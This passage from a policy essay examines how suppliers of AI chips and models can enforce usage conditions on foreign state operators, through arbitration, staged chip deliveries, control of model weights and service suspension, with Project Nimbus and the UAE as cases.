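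This is an improvement, because arbitrators in London don't take orders from Abu Dhabi. But Microsoft would have to learn about a breach and prove it, and much of the evidence would be on G42's computers. Arbitrators can draw conclusions from a refusal to hand over documents, but they can't search a server room. The UAE could also decide that secret access to the chips was worth the penalty. Abu Dhabi's state funds manage more than a trillion dollars, so only a very large sum would deter it. Microsoft also owns part of G42, so penalizing the company would damage Microsoft's own investment.

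### Staged deliveries

A licensor doesn't need a court to hold back chips that it hasn't yet delivered. Suppose an operator orders 40,000 chips and the licensor sends 5,000 every three months, releasing each batch only after inspectors have accounted for the earlier ones. If the licensor discovers a diversion, the operator loses the remaining batches. This should deter a state that wants as many chips as possible if

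chance of discovery × chips still to come > value of the diversion, measured in chips.

Assume that the chance of discovery is 50% and that the state values the diversion as much as 4,000 extra chips.

| Batches delivered | Chips still to come | Expected loss from diverting | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30,000 | 15,000 chips | Yes |
| 6 | 10,000 | 5,000 chips | Yes |
| 7 | 5,000 | 2,500 chips | No |
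| 8 | 0 | 0 | No |

The threat to withhold the remaining batches fails near the end of the order, when the operator has most of the chips. A licensor can postpone this by making access to the next generation of chips depend on the same record. The threat is also weaker if the state can buy similar chips elsewhere, because losing the remaining batches would hurt it less. An intelligence service may not care about the loss if it falls on another ministry's data centre.

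The US government gave up some of this leverage in the UAE. When each large shipment needed a licence, BIS could review the buyer's record before approving the next one. An approved buyer can now place repeated orders without applying for a licence each time. G42's approval expires in April 2027, which gives BIS another chance to review its record. The armed forces' approval has no expiry date, although BIS can amend the rule.

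### Spare parts, updates and model weights

After delivering the chips, a licensor can still withhold repairs, spare parts and software updates, but this takes a long time to have much effect. If 5% of chips failed each year and the operator could get no replacements, a security service that started with 800 chips would still have about 686 after three years. Without updates, its machines would have known security flaws, but these matter less on a network with no outside connection. A finished model also keeps working without updates.

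A stronger option for a model company is to keep the weights and run the model on its own machines outside the customer's country. The security forces of the customer's state then can't get a copy by ordering the customer to provide one or by raiding its offices. They can still demand the model's answers from the customer or send questions through a front company, but the model company can look for suspicious accounts and close them.

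Once an operator has a usable copy of the weights, the company's main remaining threat is to withhold the next version. This may work on a commercial operator with competitors, but it will have little effect on an intelligence service for which the present version is good enough. US export law helps the company less than once seemed likely, because the November rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which BIS had never enforced.

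### The power to suspend

A cloud provider can suspend an account without the customer's cooperation, as Microsoft did with some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions. This stops future use, but it can't recover earlier results or data the customer has already copied or moved, as Unit 8200 reportedly had.

The provider also needs to be able to suspend the service from outside the host state. If suspending it requires local employees, the police can order them not to. A provider that can act remotely may still face a lawsuit. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara. The refiner sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored its service within days, before the court had ruled. Microsoft has employees and many other customers in India, so an order from an Indian court would have been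 hard to ignore.

A licensor has the least protection against its own government, which can pressure both the licensor and the operator. During the dispute over Claude in February 2026, US officials reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to prioritise government orders. They designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. OpenAI provides its models to the defence department only through the cloud, so it should find it technically easier to cut off access, but it might face similar retaliation if it did.

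### The reported Project Nimbus terms

Google and Amazon reportedly gave up the power to suspend service to the Israeli government. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion that serves Israeli ministries and other public bodies, including the military. In October 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the contract forbids the companies to restrict Israel's access, even if they conclude that Israel has broken their terms of service. A company that restricted access would risk financial penalties and legal action. The reporting was based on leaked documents and people familiar with the negotiations.

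Google replied that it had always been clear about the terms of service and acceptable-use policy that govern the contract, and that nothing had changed. Israel's finance ministry said the companies had strict obligations to protect Israel's vital interests, but refused to disclose commercial terms. Neither statement settles whether the companies could cut off a customer that ignored a ban, because a contract can forbid a use without giving the supplier that right.

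If the report is accurate, Israeli security forces could openly break the companies' terms and would not need a secret order to keep the service running. The companies would have to tolerate this or break the contract. The reported terms let Israel use the services for almost anything that Israeli law allows, and Israel's legislature and courts decide what that is.

The same reports described a clause meant to get around foreign gag orders. If a foreign authority obtained Israeli data and forbade the company to tell Israel, the company would send the Israeli government a payment within 24 hours. The amount would be based on the country's dialling code, so it would be 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). If the company couldn't reveal even the country, it would pay 100,000 shekels.

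Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations when it receives lawful orders. Google said it was categorically wrong to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations, and Israel's finance ministry said it was baseless to suggest that Israel compels companies to break the law. No public evidence shows that either company sent such a payment.

A licensor might want a similar secret signal from an operator under pressure. But a state that can order a manager to keep quiet can also forbid coded warnings, and a court would probably treat the payment as a breach of the gag order. Only a manager willing to break that state's law would send the signal, and in China or the UAE they would take a serious personal risk by doing so.

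### What strict conditions cost

Some customers will choose a supplier that imposes fewer conditions. According to The Guardian's sources, Microsoft's bid for Project Nimbus suffered because the company rejected some of Israel's demands. Microsoft lost the contract, and Israel got its cloud service from other suppliers.

Government conditions can also cost a supplier a lot. When the US government began to require licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use. The November rule spreads the costs more widely. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns of interrupted services and lost revenue at data centres abroad, and notes that operators' existing contracts may not entitle them to the customer information they now need. An operator willing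 to invent its answers would spend much less than an honest one, which might have to renegotiate hundreds of contracts.

The existence of rival suppliers is a stronger argument against some licence conditions than others. A Chinese company that can't buy H200s can buy Huawei's chips, and the US government loses both the sale and any influence over how the company uses its computers. This is part of the case for selling H200s under controlled conditions, which BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. But the influence justifies the sale only if it is real, and a promise to screen customers that Chinese security forces can override provides little. Where a partner such as the UAE wants the best US chips and has no equal alternative, the licensor can ask for much more, including inspections before each delivery.

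Partner governments also have good reasons to object to a foreign supplier's power to suspend service. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself, but many European officials saw the episode as a warning that Washington could use US companies to cut them off. Giving a licensor more power to enforce its conditions increases the customer's risk from a change of government in the licensor's country.

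A contract could reduce this fear by limiting suspension to a short list of breaches and letting a neutral arbitrator review each suspension within days. The licensor could still suspend access before the review, which it needs to do if a security service is copying data. An army would probably still object, because it can't plan an operation around a system that a foreign company might switch off. If the army insists on its own copy of the model, the licensor has to decide whether to sell a copy it can't take back.
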